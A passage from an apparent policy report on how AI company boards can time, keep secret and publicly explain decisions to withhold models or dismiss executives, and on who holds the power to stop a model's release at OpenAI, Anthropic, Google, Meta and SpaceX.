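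A board invites the same kind of rush if it announces a restriction that starts later. If a ban on releasing a model begins on 1 April, managers who oppose it have a reason to release the model by 31 March. They can't do this if the ban takes effect when it is announced. A delay is therefore hard to justify for most safety decisions. The main exception is a model that customers already depend on, because withdrawing it suddenly could itself be dangerous. In that case, the board could refuse new customers immediately and give existing ones time to switch.

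A fixed date for reconsidering a decision can also attract pressure, because opponents can time resignations and press interviews for the days before the vote. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests that a market halt causes less of a rush to trade beforehand if it depends on how sharply prices are moving, rather than on a price level that everyone can see approaching. A board might copy this by reviewing a decision when the test results arrive, rather than on a date that opponents know months ahead. But it would still need a final deadline, or it could put off the review indefinitely.

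### Secrecy against consultation

Longer deliberation also makes a leak more likely, which was Sutskever's fear at OpenAI. Suppose each person who knows about a plan has a 2% chance of revealing it in any week, independently of the others. If five people know for one week, the chance of a leak is about 10%. Over 12 weeks it rises to about 70%, or 97% if ten more people know throughout. The 2% is invented, but with any fixed weekly chance, the risk grows with time and the number of people who know. Checking evidence and finding allies both take time and involve more people, so a board that does them thoroughly should plan for a leak.

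| Process | Main advantage | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and secret | Opponents can't act first | Weak evidence and few allies | OpenAI, November 2023 |
| Long and secret | Time to check facts and find a successor | After a leak, opponents can act first | Market Basket, January to May 2025 |
| Announced review with interim restrictions | Investigators can question everyone openly | The restrictions may themselves start a revolt | Market Basket, May to September 2025 |

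A board that wants to remove a chief executive probably needs some secrecy at first, because an executive who hears of the plan can lobby directors, rally staff or put pressure on witnesses. But the board can go public before the dismissal. The directors could quietly gather enough first-hand evidence to justify a suspension, and find an interim chief who agrees to defend the suspension in public. They could then suspend the executive on full pay and announce an independent investigation.

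Market Basket's directors did much of this in 2025. A suspension requires less proof than a dismissal, gives the executive a chance to reply and gives employees a reason to wait for the findings. A suspension might not have saved OpenAI's board, because the staff could have revolted against it just as quickly. Suspension is also hard on an innocent executive, who may return with less authority or find that the company has learned to manage without them.

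Secrecy is much less useful when a board is considering whether to withhold a model. The engineers who built and tested the model already know most of the results, and the board needs to hear from many of them. The board can announce a review inside the company from the start and forbid any release until the review ends. It should also forbid managers from promising customers a launch date, since a promise would make the model more expensive to withhold. Some details should stay confidential, such as a test result that would show outsiders how to misuse the model.

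### Stopping first and deliberating afterwards

A careful review can be dangerous if the harm continues while it runs. *Timing decisions as the next frontier for collective intelligence* (2023) models groups whose options disappear as time passes. Their errors fall at first as they deliberate, but later rise because they find the right answer too late to use it. When nobody knows the best moment in advance, the model implies that a group should decide earlier than its best estimate of that moment, and larger groups earlier still.

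A board can often avoid this problem by stopping first and deliberating afterwards. Suppose a company's safety team finds a possible flaw in a model that is on sale. Suspending the model costs $5 million a day. There is a 5% chance that the flaw is serious, and if it is, each day of use does $200 million of harm. Keeping the model on sale therefore does an expected $10 million of harm a day, twice the cost of suspending it. The board should suspend the model whether the review will take two days or two months, because the expected harm and the cost of suspension are both the same each day.

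If any suspension, however brief, also costs the company a one-off $30 million in lost contracts, suspending service is worthwhile only if the review will take more than six days. The company can reduce this cost in advance by reserving the right in its contracts to suspend service. It could also practise short suspensions, so that customers don't treat each one as a crisis.

American law has a similar procedure for guns. According to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*, 21 states have "red flag" laws, under which relatives or police can ask a civil court to remove a person's gun temporarily, but the court decides. An AI company could also separate these roles but act before the review, by letting its head of safety suspend a model immediately and requiring the board to confirm or end the suspension within, say, 14 days.

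If the suspension lapses on the fifteenth day unless the board renews it, managers who want the model back need only delay the tests, much as thalidomide could have gone on sale if Kelsey had missed a deadline. If it continues until the board ends it, one official's early suspicion could keep a harmless model off the market for months. The board could compromise by extending the suspension automatically while the tests are unfinished, up to a fixed limit, when the directors must vote with whatever evidence they have.

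A company can stop something first and review it later only while it still controls what it wants to stop. It can suspend a chief executive, or save a partly trained model and resume the run later. But it can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so any review has to finish before publication.

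## Do prepared public reasons reduce the backlash?

After checking its evidence, a board still has to explain its decision. OpenAI's directors explained theirs in 2023 with one sentence about Altman's candour. They could instead have issued prepared public reasons, meaning an explanation of the decision and the evidence for it, written and cleared with lawyers before the announcement. Nobody seems to have tested this experimentally at an AI company, but since the 1980s psychologists have studied how people react to pay cuts, layoffs and refusals when managers explain them well, badly or not at all.

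### A pay cut explained well and badly

Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, studied an American manufacturer that had lost two large contracts. To avoid layoffs, it cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. Greenberg chose at random which plant would get a full explanation.

At that plant, the company president met the staff for about 90 minutes, showed charts of the lost income, expressed regret several times and answered questions for about an hour. The president also promised that everyone, from the top down, would take the same cut. At the other plant, a vice president announced the cut in about 15 minutes, took one or two questions and left to catch a plane. A third plant did not cut pay. Greenberg measured theft by the share of tools and supplies that went missing without explanation.

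| During the ten weeks | Cut explained well | Cut explained badly | No cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock missing | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Resignations | 1 of 63 | 12 of 52 | 0 of 65 |

Theft was 5.2 percentage points higher where the company explained the cut badly than at the plant with no cut, and 2 points higher where it explained the cut well. Almost a quarter of the workers who got the bad explanation resigned, which matters more than the theft to a board that fears employees will threaten to quit.

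Each condition was a single plant, however, so some unknown difference between the plants could have produced these results. This is less likely because the workforces were similar and theft rates had not differed significantly before the cut. The good explanation also combined several things, including more information, more sympathy and a more senior speaker. According to Bobocel and Zdaniuk's (2005) review, *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, Greenberg separated information from sympathy in later experiments and found that each helped and that they worked best together.

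A board could easily copy the charts and the hour of questions, but the promise that everyone would share the loss would be harder to copy. Directors who own no shares are less likely to have a selfish reason for their decision, but they are asking employees to accept a loss that they will not share.

### Why excuses work better than justifications

Shaw, Wild and Colquitt combined 54 samples in *To justify or excuse?* (2003) and found that explanations strongly affected whether people thought a decision was fair and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. The effects were larger when the outcome was bad. PLANSPONSOR's *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications* reports that people in these studies were 43% less likely to retaliate after an adequate explanation. Retaliation included theft, complaints and anger, so a board can't infer from this figure how many fewer people would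 sign a letter against it.

Excuses did better than justifications. People who give an excuse admit that the event was bad but deny responsibility for it, while people who give a justification accept responsibility but argue that the event was less bad than it looks or served a higher purpose. Shaw's explanation, according to PLANSPONSOR, is that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what might have happened. A good excuse shows that nothing else was feasible, but a justification leaves people to argue about whether the purpose was worth the harm.

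This is awkward for a board making a safety decision, because its honest reason is nearly always a justification. The directors could have released the model and chose not to. A precommitment brings their explanation closer to an excuse, because they can say that a limit they published a year ago requires them to withhold the model. The regulators who closed failing banks under the 1991 law had the same advantage.

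But the directors should not exaggerate how little choice they had. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe one experiment in which an inadequate excuse for a diversity policy made the policy seem less fair than no explanation did. In another, a polite message or an apology that contained no real information made people more suspicious of manipulation than silence did. In a third, people liked a manager more when the manager blamed others for a refusal, but they also saw the manager as a weaker leader.

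How employees react also depends on who tells them about a decision. In a study of layoffs that Bobocel and Zdaniuk cite, the remaining employees thought the process was fairer if they had first heard about the layoffs from their own manager rather than another source, such as the company's announcement. The difference was larger among those who had got on well with that manager 15 months earlier. In a hospital reorganisation, nurses were more likely to believe the reasons management gave if they already trusted management and if their colleagues believed the reasons. Most employees have never met their company's directors, so a board usually needs someone the staff already trust to vouch for its decision, as OpenAI's directors needed Murati to.

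### Fair process matters most when the news is bad

In *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 samples of people reacting to decisions, including layoffs, pay freezes, drug tests and court-ordered arbitration. People who did badly reacted much more angrily if they thought the procedure was unfair, while people who got what they wanted cared relatively little about how the decision was made. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not calculate an average effect, because the studies measured such different reactions.

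*Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity on Victims and Survivors* (1994) reports three studies of layoffs, covering people who had lost their jobs, people who had kept them and people who knew they would soon be laid off. People who thought the process unfair reacted worse the more they felt they had lost, while the size of the loss made no detectable difference to those who thought it fair. Part of this pattern may arise because people who are already angry about a decision judge the procedure more harshly.

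According to Brockner and Wiesenfeld, a procedure usually seems fair when decision-makers use accurate information, apply the same standard to everyone, set aside their own interests, listen to those affected and provide a way to correct mistakes. A board can't add these qualities when it writes its announcement. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman without letting him answer their concerns, and in a longer statement they would have had to admit that or leave it out. A board could therefore draft its public reasons before it votes. If it can't write an honest account that makes the process sound fair, it should probably fix the process first.

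### Admitting weaknesses before opponents find them

Difficult decisions usually involve embarrassing facts, such as a flawed test or a director who voted no. Lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when they reveal damaging evidence about their own client before the other side can. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, tested this in two mock trials, with 257 and 148 students. In both, the evidence did less harm when the side it hurt brought it up first, apparently because that side then seemed more credible.

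More recent experiments suggest how much this helps. In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (2024), Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues told students about a politician who had accepted a prohibited donation. On a scale from 1 to 9, students rated his trustworthiness at 3.8 when a committee exposed him and 4.8 when he confessed. The rating rose to 5.6 when he also explained why he was confessing, and to 5.7 when he instead explained how he had found the problem. Giving both explanations did no better than giving one.

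Across their six experiments, with 1,573 participants, confessing first and adding an explanation each had a small effect on trust (a correlation of 0.13). The explanation did not make him, or the doctor who replaced him in some experiments, seem more competent. A board accused of amateurism, as OpenAI's was, would need something other than an explanation to answer that charge.

The benefit can also disappear if listeners think the disclosure is a tactic. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that early disclosure stopped working once the opposing lawyer told mock jurors that it was a tactic. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that it worked for companies when the audience was not explicitly aware of an attempt to persuade. If a board volunteered one trivial flaw to look honest, its opponents could easily point out the tactic. Zhou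 and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real crises and suggest that the effect of early disclosure differs between cultures.

### Answering objections in advance

A board can also describe and rebut its opponents' arguments before the opponents make them. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine that contains a weakened virus. William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis first tested it in 1961, and Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated their experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities.

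The students considered two statements that almost everyone accepts, about the value of antibiotics and of spending on education. Some read essays that raised objections to these statements and answered them, some read only arguments in favour, and some read nothing. Two to seven days later, they all read a strong attack on each statement. The students who had read objections and answers kept more of their original belief than either of the other groups.

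A 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains also found that inoculation helped overall, though Fransen and colleagues note that some studies found no benefit or the opposite effect. In the meta-analysis, rebutting some objections protected people about as well against objections that hadn't been rebutted, so directors don't have to predict every argument. The protection weakened after about two weeks, so a board facing a long dispute would need to repeat its case.

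Fransen and colleagues excluded 188 students who did not believe the statements strongly enough at the start, because the experiment tested how to protect existing beliefs. Employees who have just heard that their company will withhold its best model may not already agree with the board. Inoculation might keep the safety team and other early supporters from withdrawing their support, but these results give little reason to expect it to convert opponents.

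### Komen's two reasons in three days

Susan G. Komen, an American breast cancer charity, had for years paid for breast examinations at Planned Parenthood, which provides reproductive health care, including abortions. In December 2011 Komen privately told Planned Parenthood that it would no longer be eligible for grants. The Associated Press broke the news on 31 January 2012. A Komen spokeswoman said that a new rule barred grants to any organisation under official investigation, and a Republican congressman was investigating Planned Parenthood.

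Critics called the rule a pretext. They pointed out that Penn State University, which was under investigation over child sexual abuse by a former football coach, still had a Komen grant. On 2 February Nancy Brinker, Komen's founder and chief executive, emphasised a different reason, saying Komen preferred to fund organisations that performed mammograms themselves instead of referring women elsewhere. The next day Komen apologised, said only criminal and conclusive investigations would disqualify an applicant, and made Planned Parenthood eligible again.

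No new evidence about Planned Parenthood's breast examinations had appeared in those three days, so Komen reversed its decision under pressure. It had more than a month to prepare but let others announce the decision. Its first reason relied on a standard it did not apply to everyone, and its second reason made the first look untrue.

A consistent explanation might not have saved the decision, though. Many of Komen's supporters objected to ending the grants, whatever the reason, and within days donors had given Planned Parenthood far more than Komen had withdrawn. The changing reasons may have resulted from a weak case as much as they caused the collapse. Before announcing a decision, a board can still check that every spokesperson will give the same reason and that it is the real one.

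### Why boards say so little

Boards often have legitimate reasons to keep quiet. A dismissed executive can sue over a false statement that damages his reputation. In American law truth is a defence, and a well-known executive generally also has to show that the directors knew their statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive, and it lets the executive's lawyers demand the directors' messages and question the directors under oath.

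Confidentiality agreements can prevent a board from explaining itself, as happened at the University of Virginia in 2012. Witnesses may also have spoken to an investigator only because they expected to stay anonymous. One distinctive detail can identify someone even without a name.

Directors also worry about legal privilege, the rule that usually lets a company keep its conversations with its lawyers out of court. If the company publishes its lawyers' report, it may lose that protection, sometimes for other documents on the same subject. But the rule doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a board can usually publish a date or a test result without publishing what its lawyers thought of it.

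*How to tell the crisis* (2025) notes that crisis teams and lawyers often disagree, because crisis teams want quick, full disclosure, while fear of legal consequences leads many organisations to hesitate or say nothing. The study's experiments on companies that had broken the law support disclosing early, but they measured public attitudes and willingness to invest, not the later consequences in court.

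These obstacles are much greater for dismissals than for decisions about models. A dismissed executive can sue for defamation, and explaining the dismissal may require accusing someone of lying. By contrast, OpenAI could say publicly in September 2026 that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A board that dismisses an executive may have to say less about the evidence and more about the process, such as who investigated, how many people they interviewed and whether the executive had a chance to reply.

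### A package for a withheld model

Take the earlier example of a board that withholds a model because it might help someone build a biological weapon. With invented figures, its public statement might read:

> We are withholding Model X. In our tests, 120 people without scientific training planned a series of laboratory tasks. Those using the model got 31% of the steps right, and those using only a search engine got 12%. That is a gain of 19 percentage points, and our safety framework sets the limit at 10. Two outside laboratories repeated the test and found gains of 15 and 22 points. The test measured planning, not laboratory work, and some of our own researchers think it overstates the danger. We are not publishing the tasks, because they could help someone cause harm. We expect to lose about $200 million in sales this quarter, and the staff share sale may be late. We will reconsider when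 both laboratories have tested our new safeguards, and by 30 June at the latest. We will release the model if they find a gain below 10 points. We will also reconsider if a rival releases a model with the same ability. Our head of research has read the full results and supports this decision.

In the statement, the board admits the test's weakness and the cost to staff before anyone else can reveal them. The statement also shows that the limit existed before the result, and it ends with the conditions for reopening the decision.

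Before the board announces the decision, the head of research should agree in writing to defend it. For a dismissal, the named successor should do the same. Asking them first lets the directors find out whether nobody senior will agree while they can still change their plan.

The board should also brief the people whom others will ask for an opinion. Telling team leaders a few hours before the announcement would let most staff hear the news from their own manager, while leaving little time for a leak. Researchers with the right clearance could read the full test results. The company's main cloud supplier and largest customers should hear at about the same time as the staff, with details of any contract the decision affects. Investors are harder to brief early because, once a company's shares trade publicly, American rules generally forbid it to give selected investors important news before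 everyone else, unless those investors agree to keep it confidential.

Managers will also need answers to the obvious objections, and some of these require work before the board votes.

| Likely objection | What the board needs for an honest answer |
|---|---|
| "A rival will release the same thing next month." | An estimate of how much the delay would reduce the danger, and a plan for what to do if a rival does release one |
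| "The test is unrealistic." | The outside laboratories' results and a list of the test's known flaws |
| "You invented this limit to stop our model." | The date of the limit, and the scores of earlier models on the same test |
| "I was counting on the share sale." | A likely new date, and any compensation the company can afford |
| "Part-time directors don't understand the product." | The names of the technical staff who advised the board, if they consent, and a fair summary of those who disagreed |

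### When reasons backfire or fail

A detailed statement gives opponents more to attack. If each factual claim independently has a 5% chance of containing an error, a statement with five claims has a 23% chance of containing at least one, and a statement with 20 claims has a 64% chance. Opponents can then use one wrong date to cast doubt on everything else. Volcker held out while speaking mostly in generalities, but almost no one could leave the Federal Reserve. A board whose staff can leave might publish a few facts that would justify the decision by themselves, have someone outside the project check each one, and leave out weaker arguments.

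A more troubling objection is that explanations can make people accept bad decisions. Greenberg's workers had no way to check the president's figures, and the same charts and expressions of regret might have calmed them even if the pay cut had been unnecessary. A sympathetic speech, like a public commitment, may protect wrong decisions as well as right ones. Evidence that outsiders can check is better because it should support a sound decision and expose a poor one. This is a strong reason to include the outside laboratories' results in the statement, even if a warm speech from the chief executive would calm the staff more.

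Reasons may also fail to reduce the backlash if people stand to lose enough money. Greenberg's workers lost 15% of their pay for ten weeks, or a week and a half's wages in total. Many of OpenAI's employees probably had far more at stake in the 2023 share sale. The layoff studies are more encouraging, since losing a job is a large loss and fair treatment still seemed to matter. But those workers had little power to reverse the decision. Employees who could reverse one by signing a letter might do so to protect their money, even if they thought the board had behaved fairly.

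But a board may not need to persuade most of its staff. In the earlier example of ten employees with a job guarantee, two signed a protest letter at once and the other eight followed. If a briefing had persuaded either of the first two not to sign, only one person would have signed, because everyone else was waiting for at least two signatures. Real employees are less predictable, and an organiser can always approach someone else. Still, the example suggests that an explanation is most useful before the first few people sign, so a board that starts drafting its reasons after the letter appears has probably missed the best time to give them.

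## Who can stop a model at the leading AI companies, and who can take that power away?

A board's decision lasts only while the people who made it have the power to enforce it, however well they explain it. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit can stop a model's release. At Anthropic, executives decide, and a separate trust elects most of the board that oversees them. At Google, Meta and SpaceX, the power stays with management and the founders who control most of the votes.

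### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as one of its leaders, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee that September, when the board gave it authority to delay releases. OpenAI said in an update on its safety practices that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model and would receive regular reports on later models.

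The committee had four members in November 2025, including its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, according to Fortune (2025). D'Angelo, the only director left from the 2023 board, is also a member, according to Inside Philanthropy. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to the committee. He led research at OpenAI until 2021 on making AI systems behave as intended, and later tested advanced models for the US government. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

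Much of the committee's present strength comes from agreements that OpenAI made in October 2025 with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both officials could have challenged its restructuring. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) wanted the company's safety mission to take priority over investors' financial interests. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the detailed terms:

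- The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- The company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions, and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
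- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and see the information its directors receive.

The third term goes further than Anthropic's legal duty to balance its mission against stockholders' interests. An OpenAI director who votes to withhold a model doesn't have to show that withholding it will eventually be profitable.

The terms explicitly allow the committee to halt a release, but they are less clear about whether it can halt training. They give it oversight of "model development and deployment", which could include a training run. But Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security matter.

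### Who could weaken the committee

The Foundation's board chooses the committee's members and could presumably replace them. Under the California agreement, the Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it approves a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its rights to choose directors. It must also give "advance notice" before materially changing the committee's authority, but the agreement sets no minimum period. It doesn't have to give notice before replacing a committee member. The attorney general could use any notice period to object or go to court, but has no veto. The Foundation's board may also decide to give up the special shares through which it controls the company.

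Nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, are also directors of the company. So if the committee halted a valuable model, most of the people who could change the committee's membership would also be responsible for the company's business. OpenAI says the overlap helps the mission and commercial success advance together and avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who oversee the business are more likely to hear about a problem early.

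California required that, within a year, at least one director besides Kolter serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Christiano's appointment seems to meet this requirement, since he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. But the agreement refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the company's.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff. It also objected that two directors appointed in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Robert Weissman, head of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, was more hopeful,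 and told LAist that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. Kolter's testimony in May 2026 supports Bartlett's reading, since he said that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance.

The committee also depends on the company for information. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI disputed this. Even if the team remains, it works for the company rather than the committee. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has formal authority over releases, but its real authority depends on what the company's staff find and pass on.

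### Anthropic's officer, trust and founders

Anthropic separates the power to stop a model from the power to choose who holds it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* appears to have scored the policy Anthropic had before February 2026. The paper describes an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving training and deployment decisions. The officer and the chief executive receive reports on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work. They share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company.

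The trust therefore sees the evidence but cannot itself halt a release. Fortune reported in October 2026 that, under the structure in Anthropic's prospectus from that month, the trust elects a majority of the board and the trustees may not directly hold company stock. The directors it elects could vote to withhold a model or dismiss the chief executive, and the trust could replace any who refused.

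Anthropic's seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the stockholder votes on almost everything except the trust's seats. This protects Anthropic from a revolt by outside investors, who can't win those votes without the founders. But the protection is much less useful if the founders want to release the model. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which may reduce their financial temptation but won't reduce their voting power. They lose control if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

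The trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic can amend the arrangement. In its first description of the trust, in 2023, the company disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could do so without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies and the founders' shares count towards the supermajority, neither the founders nor outside investors could reach it alone, but they could together. Both groups may want the revenue from a model that the trust's directors are withholding.

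Changing the safety policy is easier. The board approves changes after consulting the trust. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that in February 2026 Anthropic softened its promise to pause. The company explained the change publicly and at length.

Anthropic's main defence of the trust is that people with no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors. The company also made it easier for staff to object. Under the policy that was scored, employees could report a breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about the officer could go to the board. Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. These arrangements have two weaknesses. The trustees, like OpenAI's committee, rely on the company's own reports, and it is unclear whether the officer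 is supposed to make decisions or challenge them.

### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind, which builds Google's most advanced models, belongs to Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of its votes through shares with extra voting power. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in the same way, and Elon Musk has long controlled SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI. The boards of all three companies could refuse to release a model, but the controlling shareholders can replace the directors. A company can also change its legal form, as xAI did in 2024 when it gave up its status as a public benefit corporation without announcing it.

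The companies' safety frameworks give management considerable discretion. Google DeepMind's refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. Google presents the framework as an addition to its existing safety practices, so there may be stronger internal rules that outsiders cannot see. Meta commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so the commitment might not apply if a rival had already released a similar model. Under xAI's framework, the company "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", but it is not required to. xAI's February 2025 draft often used "would" where the August version uses "may".

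One advantage of concentrated control is that neither investors nor a staff petition could force Zuckerberg to release a model he wanted to withhold, though staff could still leave. But nobody could make him withhold one either, so the decision depends on the judgement of one person with a large financial stake in the result.

| Company | Who can stop a model | Who chooses those people | Who can change the arrangement |
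|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation's safety committee, for releases; its power over training is unclear | The Foundation's board, which shares most of its members with the company | The Foundation's board, after notifying California's attorney general |
| Anthropic | The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the board | The trust elects most of the board, which appoints the chief executive | The board for the safety policy; stockholders may have a say over the trust |
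| Google DeepMind | Management, through unnamed corporate bodies | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can replace | Management and Alphabet's board |
| Meta | Management | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Management and the board |
| SpaceX | Management | The board, which Musk can replace | Management and the board |

### A council that lasted nine days and a board with its own trust

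A company that creates an advisory body can usually abolish it. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

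The council had not yet met, so it had made no decisions for Google to reverse. Google could have replaced James or kept her and waited, but abolishing the council ended the dispute at once and needed nobody's consent. The employees objected to a member and were not trying to escape oversight, and Google may not have been either. But a council that management can dissolve so easily is unlikely to survive a dispute over a valuable model.

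Meta made its Oversight Board much harder to abolish. The board, which began work in 2020, decides appeals over whether posts should stay on Meta's platforms. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board and in 2022 promised another $150 million. Trustees formally appoint the board's members and can remove them for breaking a code of conduct, but not for how they decide cases. Changing the board's charter requires the agreement of Meta, most of the trustees and most of the board's members.

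This protects members well from being punished for a decision, but Meta can still get around them. Meta has promised to obey the board's rulings on individual posts, but the board's policy recommendations are only advice. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board then had to apply the new rules to later cases. The board complained in April that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure. Meta also appoints the trustees and can decline to add money when the existing funds run out.

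The Oversight Board has no power over the release of AI models. A company could still copy the parts of its design that work, such as funding a safety panel several years ahead and forbidding anyone to remove members over their decisions. The panel would also need a say in any change to the safety thresholds it applies, or management could undermine its decisions by rewriting the thresholds.

### What outsiders can enforce

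Governments can support an internal committee by giving the company more to lose if it ignores its own rules. Four arrangements now do this to some degree.

| Arrangement | What it asks of companies | What happens if they don't comply |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
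| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks; the code is one way to show that they do | The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, and can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
| OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware | OpenAI must keep the committee's powers and the other promised terms | The attorneys general can go to court |
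| The White House Accord, September 2026 | Companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | No known legal penalty, because the commitments are voluntary |

The California fine is small for companies of this size. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $1 million in revenue about every 16 minutes. An official finding that a company broke its safety promises could do more damage, particularly with customers, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

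SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI has long had a detailed safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it published a second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its framework under SB 53. According to Not For Private Gain, the new document leaves out the older policy's promise to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of capability. It also mostly covers models released to the public, while the older policy covers those used inside the company too.

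OpenAI replies that the two documents together describe its practices and that it will keep using and developing the older one. That may well be true, but a director who wanted to halt a training run could no longer tell colleagues that continuing would clearly break the framework that California enforces. The law does make some changes harder to make quietly, because a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

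The European rules are stronger because companies can't escape them by writing a weaker policy. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its serious risks acceptable, using criteria they set in advance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it. A fine of 3% of annual revenue could cost Anthropic nearly $1 billion if its revenue in the second half of 2026 matched the first. But the Commission could begin enforcing these rules only in August 2026, and an order to withdraw a model would apply only in the EU.

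The attorneys general of California and Delaware have the closest view of OpenAI. Senior company executives must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and that office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine a change of control or certain other major changes. Not For Private Gain approvingly quotes Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". But both offices depend heavily on what OpenAI tells them, and neither has a comparable agreement with the other companies.

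Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the Accord to form the safety teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. An auditor's report could give a worried board independent evidence, which OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. But an auditor has no known power to stop a model, and a company that dismissed its auditor would break its agreement but not the law.

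### Two tests of these arrangements

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to say publicly who can stop a model. They accept an answer only if the company names the person who owns the decision, gives the date the arrangement took effect, and provides a number that outsiders can measure. The company must also cite a case where the stop was used or tested under independent observation, or admit that nobody has used or tested it.

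OpenAI comes closest to showing that someone can stop a model. Its current arrangement dates from October 2025, and Kolter's two formal requests are evidence that the power has been used, though no independent observer has described what happened. But the power belongs to a committee, which Rosenbacke and colleagues don't accept as a decision owner. Anthropic comes closer to naming an owner because it makes a particular officer responsible for approving decisions. However, that officer works for the company, and the more independent trust cannot stop a release. The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not clearly identify anyone.

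Rosenbacke and colleagues also found that no company had described an outsider who could stop it. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, and the European Commission can now restrict a model, but both rely on their own powers rather than a company's agreement to obey them. For a supervisor inside a company, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". Google's council would have failed on the first question. Meta's Oversight Board does fairly well on both, as long as its funding lasts.

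A named person is easier to hold responsible, but also easier to threaten or bribe. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a published map of who holds each power would show opponents where to apply pressure, so they would keep some details confidential. Their proposal would also protect the named person from dismissal by the company. Without that protection, naming one official might make a company's safety decisions easier to undo. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in companies adopting it.

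*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the 12 companies' written policies against practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. On governance, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%, and the median was 20%. OpenAI scored 90% for its board-level safety committee but 0% for internal auditing. Anthropic was the only company with a clear oversight body outside its board.

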